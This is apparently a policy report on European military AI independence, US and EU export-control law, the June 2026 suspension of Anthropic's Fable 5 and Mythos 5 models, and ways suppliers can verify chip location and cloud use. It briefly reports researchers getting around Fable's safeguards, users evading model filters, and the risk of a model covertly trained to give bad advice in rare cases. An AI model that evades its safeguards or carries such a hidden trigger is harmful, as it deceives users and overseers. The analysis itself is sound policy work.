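| Training a leading model | More than $1 billion for a single training run by 2027, on current trends | Withhold chips, and outspend the newcomer |

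Independence is furthest away in chips. No European company makes processors that compete with Nvidia's, and a factory in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design. Europe has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print such chips. A cut-off would also affect a ministry more slowly if it had a stock of processors.

Europe could build data centres, but it would start a long way behind. ECFR estimates that the EU's €20 billion gigafactory programme and France's own plans would together provide about 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training leading models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

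Nationally owned AI can also depend on foreign partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security index of sovereign AI projects, in which about 70 per cent had a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those partners were American. Many of these projects replace an American cloud service with a local data centre that uses American equipment.

These totals would matter most to a country that wanted to train leading models. Running a model takes far less. The developer of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, recommends at least 64 processors to serve it, which would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the price per processor implied by the figures above. Processors for a small installation would probably cost more each, and a ministry would also need backups, security and round-the-clock staff. Even so, the hypothetical ministry that wants to search intercepted messages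 could afford it.

Ukraine has shown that a country at war can build the surrounding software too. ECFR credits much of Ukraine's recent battlefield progress to Delta, a command system that connects drones, radars and weapons from different manufacturers across all the armed forces. EU countries run many separate systems that often cannot exchange raw data, a problem of organisation more than money.

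The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Better methods halve the computing power needed for any given level of ability roughly every eight months. A determined government can therefore always build something like last year's best model quite cheaply, but never catch up with the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent leading models. Britain is not trying to build one, but a group of British companies is building a national open-weight model on Isambard-AI and planned to release it in late 2026.

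The least supported part of ICDS's case is its call for an entire European AI ecosystem. Calcara and Bosticco (2025), of the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy in Brussels, think a complete European set of technologies is desirable in principle, but that the EU's resources are more limited than such proposals assume. They would concentrate on the parts where Europe can create the most value. ICDS's more basic demand, that European forces be able to use advanced AI without the United States, looks achievable if a model some months old is advanced enough. It is not achievable soon if commanders need the best model in the world to coordinate a battle, and nobody has published good evidence on whether they do.

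### Open-weight models as insurance

A country that cannot train a leading model can download an open-weight one, and no foreign government can then switch off its copy. The value of this protection depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones and on what the defence ministry wants to use the model for.

The most detailed measurement is the British and American test of July 2026, in which Kimi K3 got about halfway through a simulated network break-in on average. K3 completed the break-in in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers also gave the models 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models used an average of 20 of them to gain full control over what the program did. K3 could not do this with any of them, though its overall score on that test was 32 per cent,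 against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model.

The gap was therefore widest on the most difficult attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code, does not need the best models. They describe a capability that lags behind them as "a floor, not parity".

Europe gained its own option in October 2026, when the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, but size is a poor guide to ability. The July test predates Large 4, so it doesn't show how the two compare. The main attraction for a European ministry is that Mistral works under French and EU law, but an Estonian ministry would still rely on a foreign company for the next version.

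Governments could still restrict the supply of new models. In July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral responded with a statement defending open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from releasing future versions. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights on their own machines, keep enough processors to run them, and practise switching over.

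### Cost, Chinese models and the loss of a check

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, though they accept that they are generalising from one case, that of June 2026. The Storm Shadow and Starlink cases support them, at least in showing that American officials are willing to limit how an ally fights. Some people think June 2026 was an aberration. Access returned within weeks, and American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to resist another order.

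A more serious objection is that independence is expensive and reduces capability. A ministry that chose a weaker model on principle would be better defended during a cut-off but worse defended the rest of the time. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think a poorer state would almost certainly get more protection from spending on basic cybersecurity than from training models. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) warns that countries pursuing self-reliance may build incompatible systems, which would be a serious problem for an alliance that has to fight together.

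ECFR proposes a shared system whose source code every participating government can read, under a multinational authority modelled on the Linux Foundation. If the United States refused, the EU would build one with Canada, Norway, Britain and Ukraine. ECFR admits that this would be expensive but thinks that giving up control could cost more. IPPR doubts that Britain can control any essential part of the AI supply chain alone. It also recommends pooling resources with other middle powers, but to manage dependence on American models rather than end it.

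Cost is a strong objection to building a European rival to the leading American companies, but a much weaker one to maintaining a fallback. The ministry could use the best American model in normal times and pay perhaps a few tens of millions to keep another model ready. That is a significant expense for a small country, but far less than the price of a squadron of fighter aircraft.

Chinese models are harder to accept. An article in Lawfare recommends that Europe aim for models somewhat behind the leading ones, and points to Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme, which built its models on open-weight ones from Meta and China's Alibaba. A European government that built on Alibaba's models would be protecting itself from Washington with software from a country that many NATO members regard as a threat. Running the model on an air-gapped system would stop it from sending anything out,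 but would not reveal whether the developer had trained it to give bad advice in rare circumstances, which testers could easily miss. There is a risk even without bad intent, because K3's developer warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. A ministry could reasonably use such a model to translate messages but not to work on target lists. Mistral's models would let Europe avoid relying on Chinese ones, if they are good enough.

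The last objection is that independence removes a check on an ally's conduct. If Unit 8200 had kept its archive of Palestinian phone calls on its own servers, Microsoft would have had no service to disable. ICDS can reply that Europeans want their own AI partly to hold it to stricter rules than Washington's. That is a fair answer for the governments now in office, but their successors will inherit the technology and may not keep those rules.

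A better reply is that supplier governments tend to use their control to serve their own foreign policy, not to respond to how an ally behaves. Washington used its control over mission-planning software to stop Ukraine from striking targets in Russia, although Ukraine was defending itself from invasion. It reported no misuse when Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bombed Yemen with American support. The June order applied to every foreigner, whatever their government had done. Supplier control has protected few civilians so far, so little protection would be lost if an ally escaped it, though a supplier government that cared more about civilians could use the same power better.

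Independence would also make Europe a supplier. A European company that hosts models for other countries' armed forces would have the same power over them that American companies now have over Europe's. A company that publishes its models' weights, as Mistral has, gives up that power, even over armies that Europeans would never have agreed to supply.

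## Whether export law reaches an ally's use of AI

Mistral needed no export licence to publish the weights of Large 4, and an American company would not need one to publish a model either. A government that wants a say over an ally's military AI has to rely on export laws written mainly for goods, blueprints and computer files. Those laws work best on the products that most resemble weapons, and most of the AI that allied armies buy does not resemble weapons.

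### Which rules apply

The US State Department runs ITAR, the arms export rules, which cover everything on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover almost everything else, including "dual-use" products that have civilian and military customers. An exporter checks the Munitions List first and can ask the State Department for a ruling if it is unclear whether the list covers a product.

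Allies face much tighter controls on products under ITAR than on products under the EAR. A product under ITAR usually needs a licence whichever country is buying it, and the buyer must accept the American consent rules for weapons. A product under the EAR needs a licence only if its type, destination, buyer or purpose triggers one, and most sales to NATO members do not need one.

Whether a product is on the Munitions List depends mainly on what its maker designed it for. The list covers software directly related to the weapons on it and software specially designed for intelligence work that monitors the electromagnetic spectrum. If the hypothetical ministry's analysts used a program written to pick out military radio signals and a language model to read the transcripts, the signals program could well be on the list. The language model would not be, because its maker developed it for law firms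 and schools as much as for armies.

If a company later trained a special version of a model to guide a particular missile, that version would probably fall under ITAR. ITAR also covers "defense services", which include helping foreigners to use or modify weapons. An American engineer who connects an ordinary model to an ally's missile launcher may therefore need State Department approval, even though the model itself does not. The ministry could avoid that rule by having its own engineers do the work, unless they needed American technical data about the launcher.

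The chips, rented cloud capacity, hosted model and downloaded weights that the ministry wants for searching its messages are not weapons, so if export law covers them at all, they fall under the EAR.

### Military rules that leave allies out

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* contains the EAR's rules on military customers, in section 744.21. An exporter needs a licence for certain products if it knows that the buyer intends them for a military use in Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua or Venezuela, or for one of those countries' military users anywhere. A separate paragraph sets stricter rules for Russia and Belarus. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

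Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence and covers more products. According to the text reproduced in PocketLaw's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, an exporter needs a licence for "any item subject to the EAR" that it knows is going to a military-intelligence user in one of the named countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

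Sorting intercepted messages is clearly military intelligence work. If the hypothetical ministry were in Belarus, an American company would need a licence to sell it even an office printer for its analysts. Because the ministry is in an allied country, neither section applies, and the company can sell it processors without telling anyone what they are for.

Commerce could change this without a new law. In 2018, Congress told the President to control Americans' activities in connection with "foreign military intelligence services", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). That phrase names no countries, so the list of countries is BIS's own. In 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed extending the controls to more kinds of support for foreign armed forces and intelligence services, but NATO members would have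 stayed outside them.

These sections exist to keep American products from adversaries and were never meant to supervise allies. People who want to require government consent for allied uses of AI would need a new rule, and they could not plausibly present it as closing a loophole in the existing rules.

### The same gap in Europe and Britain

The European Union's dual-use rules, Regulation 2021/821, leave much the same gap. The EU's control list has no entry for a language model. Under Article 4, a government can require a licence for an unlisted product if it tells the exporter that the product may help make weapons of mass destruction, may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo, or may be used in weapons exported from the EU without permission. A sale to an allied ministry would normally meet none of these conditions. Sales between EU countries mostly need no licence, so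 an Estonian ministry could buy a private version of a French model without one.

Article 5 is the exception because it is not limited to embargoed countries. It covers unlisted products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their communications, such as phone-hacking tools. If the authorities tell an exporter that the buyer may use such a product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, the exporter needs a licence, even if the buyer is in a friendly country outside the EU. General-purpose cloud storage is not specially designed for surveillance, so Article 5 would probably not have applied to the storage of Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian calls.

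Britain kept an older version of the EU rules when it left the EU and then amended them. Since 2022 its government has been able to require a licence for any unlisted product meant for the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed country. It also added China to the countries covered, none of which is a NATO ally. The British licensing criteria that campaigners cite against the United States apply only when an exporter needs a licence.

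### Why remote use was not an export

US export law treats selling a ministry the use of a computer differently from selling it the computer. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that an export happens when hardware leaves the country, or when someone abroad receives software or controlled technology. A foreigner who uses a program on an American server but cannot download it receives none of these, so no export occurs.

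Cloud companies built their foreign business on this view, which also allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips that American law forbade them to buy. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to bring remote access under export law, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The official summary of the bill, in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, describes remote access as access by "a foreign person" through a network connection. That phrase is broad enough to include an allied ministry, although Commerce would still have to write the rules.

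The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to its Banking Committee, where it has apparently stayed. A narrower proposal, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June, and its sponsors were also thinking about China. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

### The rule that would have covered allies

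In January 2025, the Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled advanced AI almost everywhere. The rule lasted four months. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could buy advanced chips fairly freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could expect a refusal. Buyers in all other countries could buy up to a national limit, or more if they met security conditions.

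Many formal allies were in the middle group. JD Supra's list of favoured countries includes Britain, France, Germany and Norway, but not 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland and Estonia. Even in the favoured countries, some buyers had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside those countries or rent them to customers elsewhere, a promise that resembles an arms buyer's end-user certificate.

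The rule was also the first to control model weights as a category. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A company would have needed permission to send such weights to most foreign customers, though the favoured group would have had an easier route. The rule did not cover open-weight models, and it did not count answering a foreigner's questions as sending the weights abroad. It would therefore have applied if the invented ministry had asked an American company for a copy of a closed model, but it would not have affected the ministry's hosted searches.

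On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule stifled innovation and harmed relations with countries in the rule's middle group. BIS issued guidance the same day. The guidance warned exporters that chips used to train models for the military intelligence services or weapons programmes of countries such as China could require a licence, listed signs that a customer might be diverting chips, and addressed the use of Huawei's AI processors. It relied on older rules, focused on countries already treated as adversaries, and did not restrict allied armies.

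The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. This caused enough confusion that BIS had to confirm in May 2026 that exporters still needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS formally repealed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its replacement.

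An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of a standard performance measure, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. BIS regulated the sale of the chip, which avoided the question of whether renting out computing power is an export.

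The rule also covers changes of use after delivery. Suppose a data centre operator in the ministry's country buys American processors for local customers and two years later starts renting a thousand of them to a Chinese company. The operator would need an American licence, even though the processors had not moved. No other American rule comes as close to an end-use control on AI equipment inside an allied country, and it shows that Commerce can write one. But the rule restricts only which customers the operator serves, so the country's own government could use all of those processors to plan air strikes without American permission.

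BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it exempts some American-owned buyers, because it fears buyers there will divert the chips. Brazil and Thailand are major non-NATO allies of the United States, so not every formal US ally has the freedom that a Belgian ministry has.

### The order of 12 June 2026

None of these rules required a licence for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the models Anthropic released in June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable had safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and was available to a small number of organisations.

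Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards, and senior officials heard about it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find.

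On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS uses such letters to make one company obtain a licence for specified exports immediately, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. It had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This letter required a licence before Anthropic let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Deliberate violations of the export control statute can bring up to 20 years in prison, which partly explains why Anthropic complied before disputing the order.

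The order also covered foreigners inside the United States under the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as sending it to that person's home country. Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, and everyone else did too, because the company could not sort its users by nationality.

The letter to Anthropic could have disrupted an allied ministry that had no contract with the company, for example by causing the ministry's translation tool to fail. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their software for indirect connections to Anthropic's models, since many products pass requests to an AI company in the background and some switch automatically to its latest model.

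Lutnick relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June he exempted trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, which is quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

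Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. Foreign customers also did not regain access to Mythos straight away. Anthropic said it could release the model to American organisations and would "coordinate with the government" before offering it to more partners at home and abroad, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In July, therefore, an allied cyber-defence unit needed no licence to use Mythos but still had to wait for Anthropic and American officials to agree on when it could have access.

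The US government obtained something similar from another American developer without an order. On 26 June, at officials' request, that company released its newest models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Allies have no export rule to challenge in such a case because the government did not invoke one.

### Is access an export?

Commerce never published its legal reasoning, so lawyers reconstructed it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) considers three things the government might have meant to control, namely the model's weights, its answers or any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's machines, so controlling them would affect only foreign staff who work with them directly. The best argument for a wider order starts from the answers.

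1. The EAR controls "technology", which includes information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled product.
2. Some software for breaking into computers is a controlled product.
3. A model that explains how to make or use such software is giving out controlled technology.
4. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner is an export.
5. Users can get around the model's filters, so nobody knows beforehand which answers will contain such technology.
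6. Commerce may therefore require a licence before any foreigner uses the model at all.

The early steps are reasonable. If an allied officer asks Mythos for code that breaks into a Russian command network, and the model writes it, the answer may well be controlled technology, and it has crossed a border. Supporters of the order can add that foreign companies copy American models by "distillation", asking a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Enough use might therefore amount to taking the model itself.

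The problem lies between the fourth step and the last. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that a foreigner's "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. A release requires that the information be revealed. Someone who has not asked Mythos for dangerous information has not received any, and the possibility that they might ask later is the kind of potential access that BIS excluded.

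The essay answers the distillation argument by comparing models with ordinary software. A programmer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, though slowly and badly. The EAR still excludes finished programs from the deemed-export rule, and it would be odd if slow extraction made a model a controlled release when it does not do so for other software. This is a good reply about foreigners inside the United States, but it helps less abroad, since sending finished software to another country is an export.

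Critics also point out that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not specify any kind of answer or identify the controlled products that the answers might help someone make. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that if Commerce already had power over remote access, the House would hardly have needed to pass a bill to create it. This argument deserves less weight than critics give it, because legislators often pass bills to settle a doubt, and courts are wary of drawing conclusions from bills that never became law.

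On balance, the critics of a ban on all foreign use have the better case. The government has a respectable case for controlling certain answers, mainly about cyberattacks and other weapons. That narrower power would hardly affect the invented ministry, because a translated radio message about fuel lorries does not help anyone build a controlled product.

### Why section 744.22 was a strange choice

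Lutnick gave two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b), which lets BIS write to a company when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in the named countries.

Lutnick had some evidence that foreign military intelligence might use the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared Chinese or Russian intelligence services might do so, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would certainly interest them. But the order relied on section 744.22, a rule about a handful of countries, to require a licence for every foreigner. Lutnick did not explain which intelligence use he had in mind, or why a Canadian lawyer's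 access created the same danger as a Russian officer's. Perversely, the order also cut off allied intelligence services, although section 744.22 does not restrict sales to them.

The other ground had problems too. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's process for identifying emerging technologies, which involves consulting other agencies and giving public notice (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had similar capabilities, and who would decide when access could return. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

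Other laws would not have helped much. The Treasury already uses its emergency sanctions powers to forbid some cloud services to Russia, so those powers clearly cover services. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, however, Congress has exempted "informational materials" from them, which might include a model's answers, and the existing emergency order on information technology addresses threats from foreign adversaries and mostly covers imports. To use these powers against a French or Dutch ministry, a President would have to declare an emergency that covered it.

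### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the order went beyond the export control statute and the emergency sanctions law, and that a model's answers are informational materials.

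Legion dropped the case after regaining access, so no judge ruled on whether using a model counts as an export. Its lawyers complain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

Another challenge would be difficult to bring. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual process for challenging agency actions in court, so a plaintiff has to show that Commerce had no power to act at all or that it violated the Constitution. An order lasting 18 days will usually end before a court rules. Commerce has therefore been able to keep its legal theory without defending it, and the next company to receive such a letter will have to decide within hours whether to risk prosecution by testing that theory.

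### What Washington can do to each form of supply

For a ministry in a NATO country that uses ordinary commercial products, the position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Form | Licence needed now | What the US government could do quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Normally none. The buyer needs permission to resell them to restricted countries or to host large amounts of computing for those countries' companies. | Order the maker to stop further shipments, and probably software updates |
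| Rented cloud capacity | None for the rental | Order the provider to stop, on the disputed theory that remote use is an export |
| Hosted model | None | Repeat the June order, which no court has tested |
| Weights under contract | Normally none since the repeal of the control on weights | Require a licence before delivery. Afterwards, forbid new versions and resale. |
| Open weights | None, because the EAR does not cover published software | Try to discourage companies from publishing the next model |

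Washington's legal authority is strongest over chips, because a chip is clearly an export, but cutting off the supply of chips takes the longest to have an effect. It can cut off access to a hosted model in an afternoon, even though its legal authority there is weakest and might not hold up in court. An allied ministry's lawyers may find the weak legal basis reassuring, but its commanders will care more about how quickly they could lose access.

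Being an ally does not protect a country from deliberate export restrictions. In December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the defence procurement agency of Turkey, a NATO member, for buying Russian air-defence missiles. The sanctions included a ban on granting the agency American export licences. This was a serious penalty for an agency that bought aircraft parts, but it would have had little effect on access to a hosted model, which needed no licence.

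The American government can cut off most forms of AI supply to an ally, but it has hardly any right to veto or monitor what the ally does with them. It could acquire both rights under its existing powers. The Commerce Department routinely attaches conditions to the licences it grants. It could send a letter requiring a licence for an ally's use of a model, then grant a licence that allowed translation but not target selection. This would amount to requiring American consent for end uses, without a new statute or public debate. The ally's defence ministry might well accept if the alternative was losing the model. Commerce would then have to find out whether the ministry was complying.

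## Whether a supplier can see what a military does with its AI

A licence that let the hypothetical ministry use a model for translation but not for choosing targets would achieve little if nobody outside the ministry could tell the two uses apart. How much a supplier can see depends mostly on whose computers run the model. A company that hosts the model can in principle record every request the ministry sends. If the ministry runs the model on its own computers, a supplier may know only that it sold the ministry some chips.

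### Chips and the people who inspect them

A chip maker knows what it shipped and to whom, and learns more only by checking after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten near-term checks. They rate how reliably each would detect a violation and how much access it needs, relying on their own judgement, not on tests. These are the main ones:

| Check | How it works | Effectiveness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
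| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers in the data centre with export records | High | Invasive |
| Random return requests | The owner must send a particular chip to a place such as a US embassy within a day or two | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal delay | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | High | Not invasive |
| Customer checks | The exporter researches the buyer's owners, managers and stated purpose | Medium | Not invasive |
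| Audits of capacity supplied | Auditors add up the computing that a cloud company has provided to each customer | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Line-of-business checks | An auditor compares the buyer's stated purpose with its known business | Low | Not invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald had smugglers in mind, so "high" means that shell companies, brokers and state-linked buyers would struggle to evade the check. With an ally, a customer check would confirm only that the buyer is a defence ministry. A line-of-business check would be useless, because any military purpose fits a defence ministry's business.

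Inspectors can also be fooled. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and posed as their end user. The men allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, one of them and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. The indictment also describes false leases and a "friendly" auditor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

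These are allegations, and the manufacturer says the men deceived it too. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment runs, look for signs that labels have been tampered with, and verify the identity of whoever shows them round, because one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant. An ally has less reason to build a fake data centre. But the case suggests a weakness in the kind of inspection that weapons exporters rely on, since the serial numbers inspectors count may not belong to the equipment they are attached to.

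### Finding a chip by timing its replies

The cheapest way to locate a chip after delivery is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the round trip. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to answer, which proves which chip is replying. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is nearby.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, uses a signal's round-trip time to calculate the greatest possible distance to a chip. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, or about 5 each way, the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres. An owner with a radio or satellite link might send signals faster than fibre allows, so a cautious official would use the speed of light in a vacuum,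 about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which gives a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

If a server in Warsaw gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the fibre calculation rules out Moscow, about 1,150 kilometres away, but the light-speed calculation does not. The light-speed calculation is harder to cheat, but its larger circle takes in more foreign territory, so a chip in the right country more often fails to prove that it is there. IAPS suspects that this could happen more than half the time.

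Servers closer to a chip give a more precise estimate of its location. A round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometres by fibre, roughly the distance from Gdańsk in Poland to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used 168 measuring points around the world to place a rented Nvidia chip within 44 kilometres of the data centre where its provider said it was. The quickest reply took 0.79 milliseconds. They could place another chip, which had no measuring point as close, only within 270 kilometres.

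A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is near the server that contacted it, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply proves nothing about the chip's location, since the owner can delay it. The owner could still cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and answering from somewhere else. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this possible for someone with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying each chip by small quirks in its hardware instead, as do Alpay and Alpay.

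Nvidia offers software that can show customers where their chips are, but customers must opt in, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check, whether by inspection, company declaration or timed signals. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking.

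Even a perfect location check would not show a supplier how a chip is used. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the method does not expose the data a chip processes. A chip translating radio messages and a chip ranking targets would send the same answer in the same time. The check also requires a network connection, and an ally is likely to do its most secret work on air-gapped systems, which cannot answer an outside server.

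### What a cloud company's records show

A company that rents out processors sees more, because it has to bill customers for their use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists data that providers already collect, including the type and number of processors, hours of use, power draw and network traffic. It rates this kind of monitoring as possible today, although each provider sees only its own customers.

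Auditors could use these records to calculate the total number of operations. Avellar and Grunewald multiply a processor's top speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of processors. If the ministry rents 100 processors, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and runs them at half speed for 30 days, the total is about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is roughly a thousandth of the repealed Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for controlling a model's weights, so the auditors could be confident that the ministry was not training a leading model.

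The total would be the same whether the processors had spent the month translating messages or proposing targets. Software can recognise AI training from its pattern of power and network use, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. It would not help to tell translation from target selection, because both run a finished model rather than train one. Avellar and Grunewald accept that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

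To learn more, the cloud company would have to look at what the customer stores. Microsoft's investigation of the Israeli defence ministry shows how much a company may learn without doing so. In its statement of 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it could not see software on customers' own machines or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Its finding of no evidence of harm therefore covered only part of the ministry's computing.

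Microsoft announced its second review on 15 August because the Guardian's allegations were "additional and precise". On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's content, and Microsoft confirmed in its final summary that its outside lawyers and technical consultants had not done so either. The company's own business records were enough for it to disable some services, but The Decoder points out that the investigation did not establish exactly what the unit had stored or how it used the material.

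Smith cited "our customer privacy commitments", rather than a technical limit, as the obstacle to Microsoft looking. A promise is easier to change than a technical barrier, and a contract with an armed force could allow the company to open files when it has good evidence of a breach. But hospitals and law firms rely on the same promise when they buy cloud storage, and they would want to know that the exception could never apply to them.

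A company also learns about its customers from its staff. In *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business judges that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". According to the institute, a team Microsoft later sent to Israel found that certain units might have violated the company's code of ethics. A supplier that relies only on billing records therefore ignores its staff, who are one of its better sources, though not a dependable one.

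### What Google expected not to see

Google's Nimbus contract lets Israel use the service for nearly any lawful purpose. In December 2020, before Google signed it, company lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that they would have to accept terms that Google could not negotiate and Israel could change on its own. Google would also have "almost no ability to sue" over breaches of the permitted uses, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). Israeli contract documents barred any restriction on the type of system or information that government customers could move to the service, "including vital systems of high sensitivity level".

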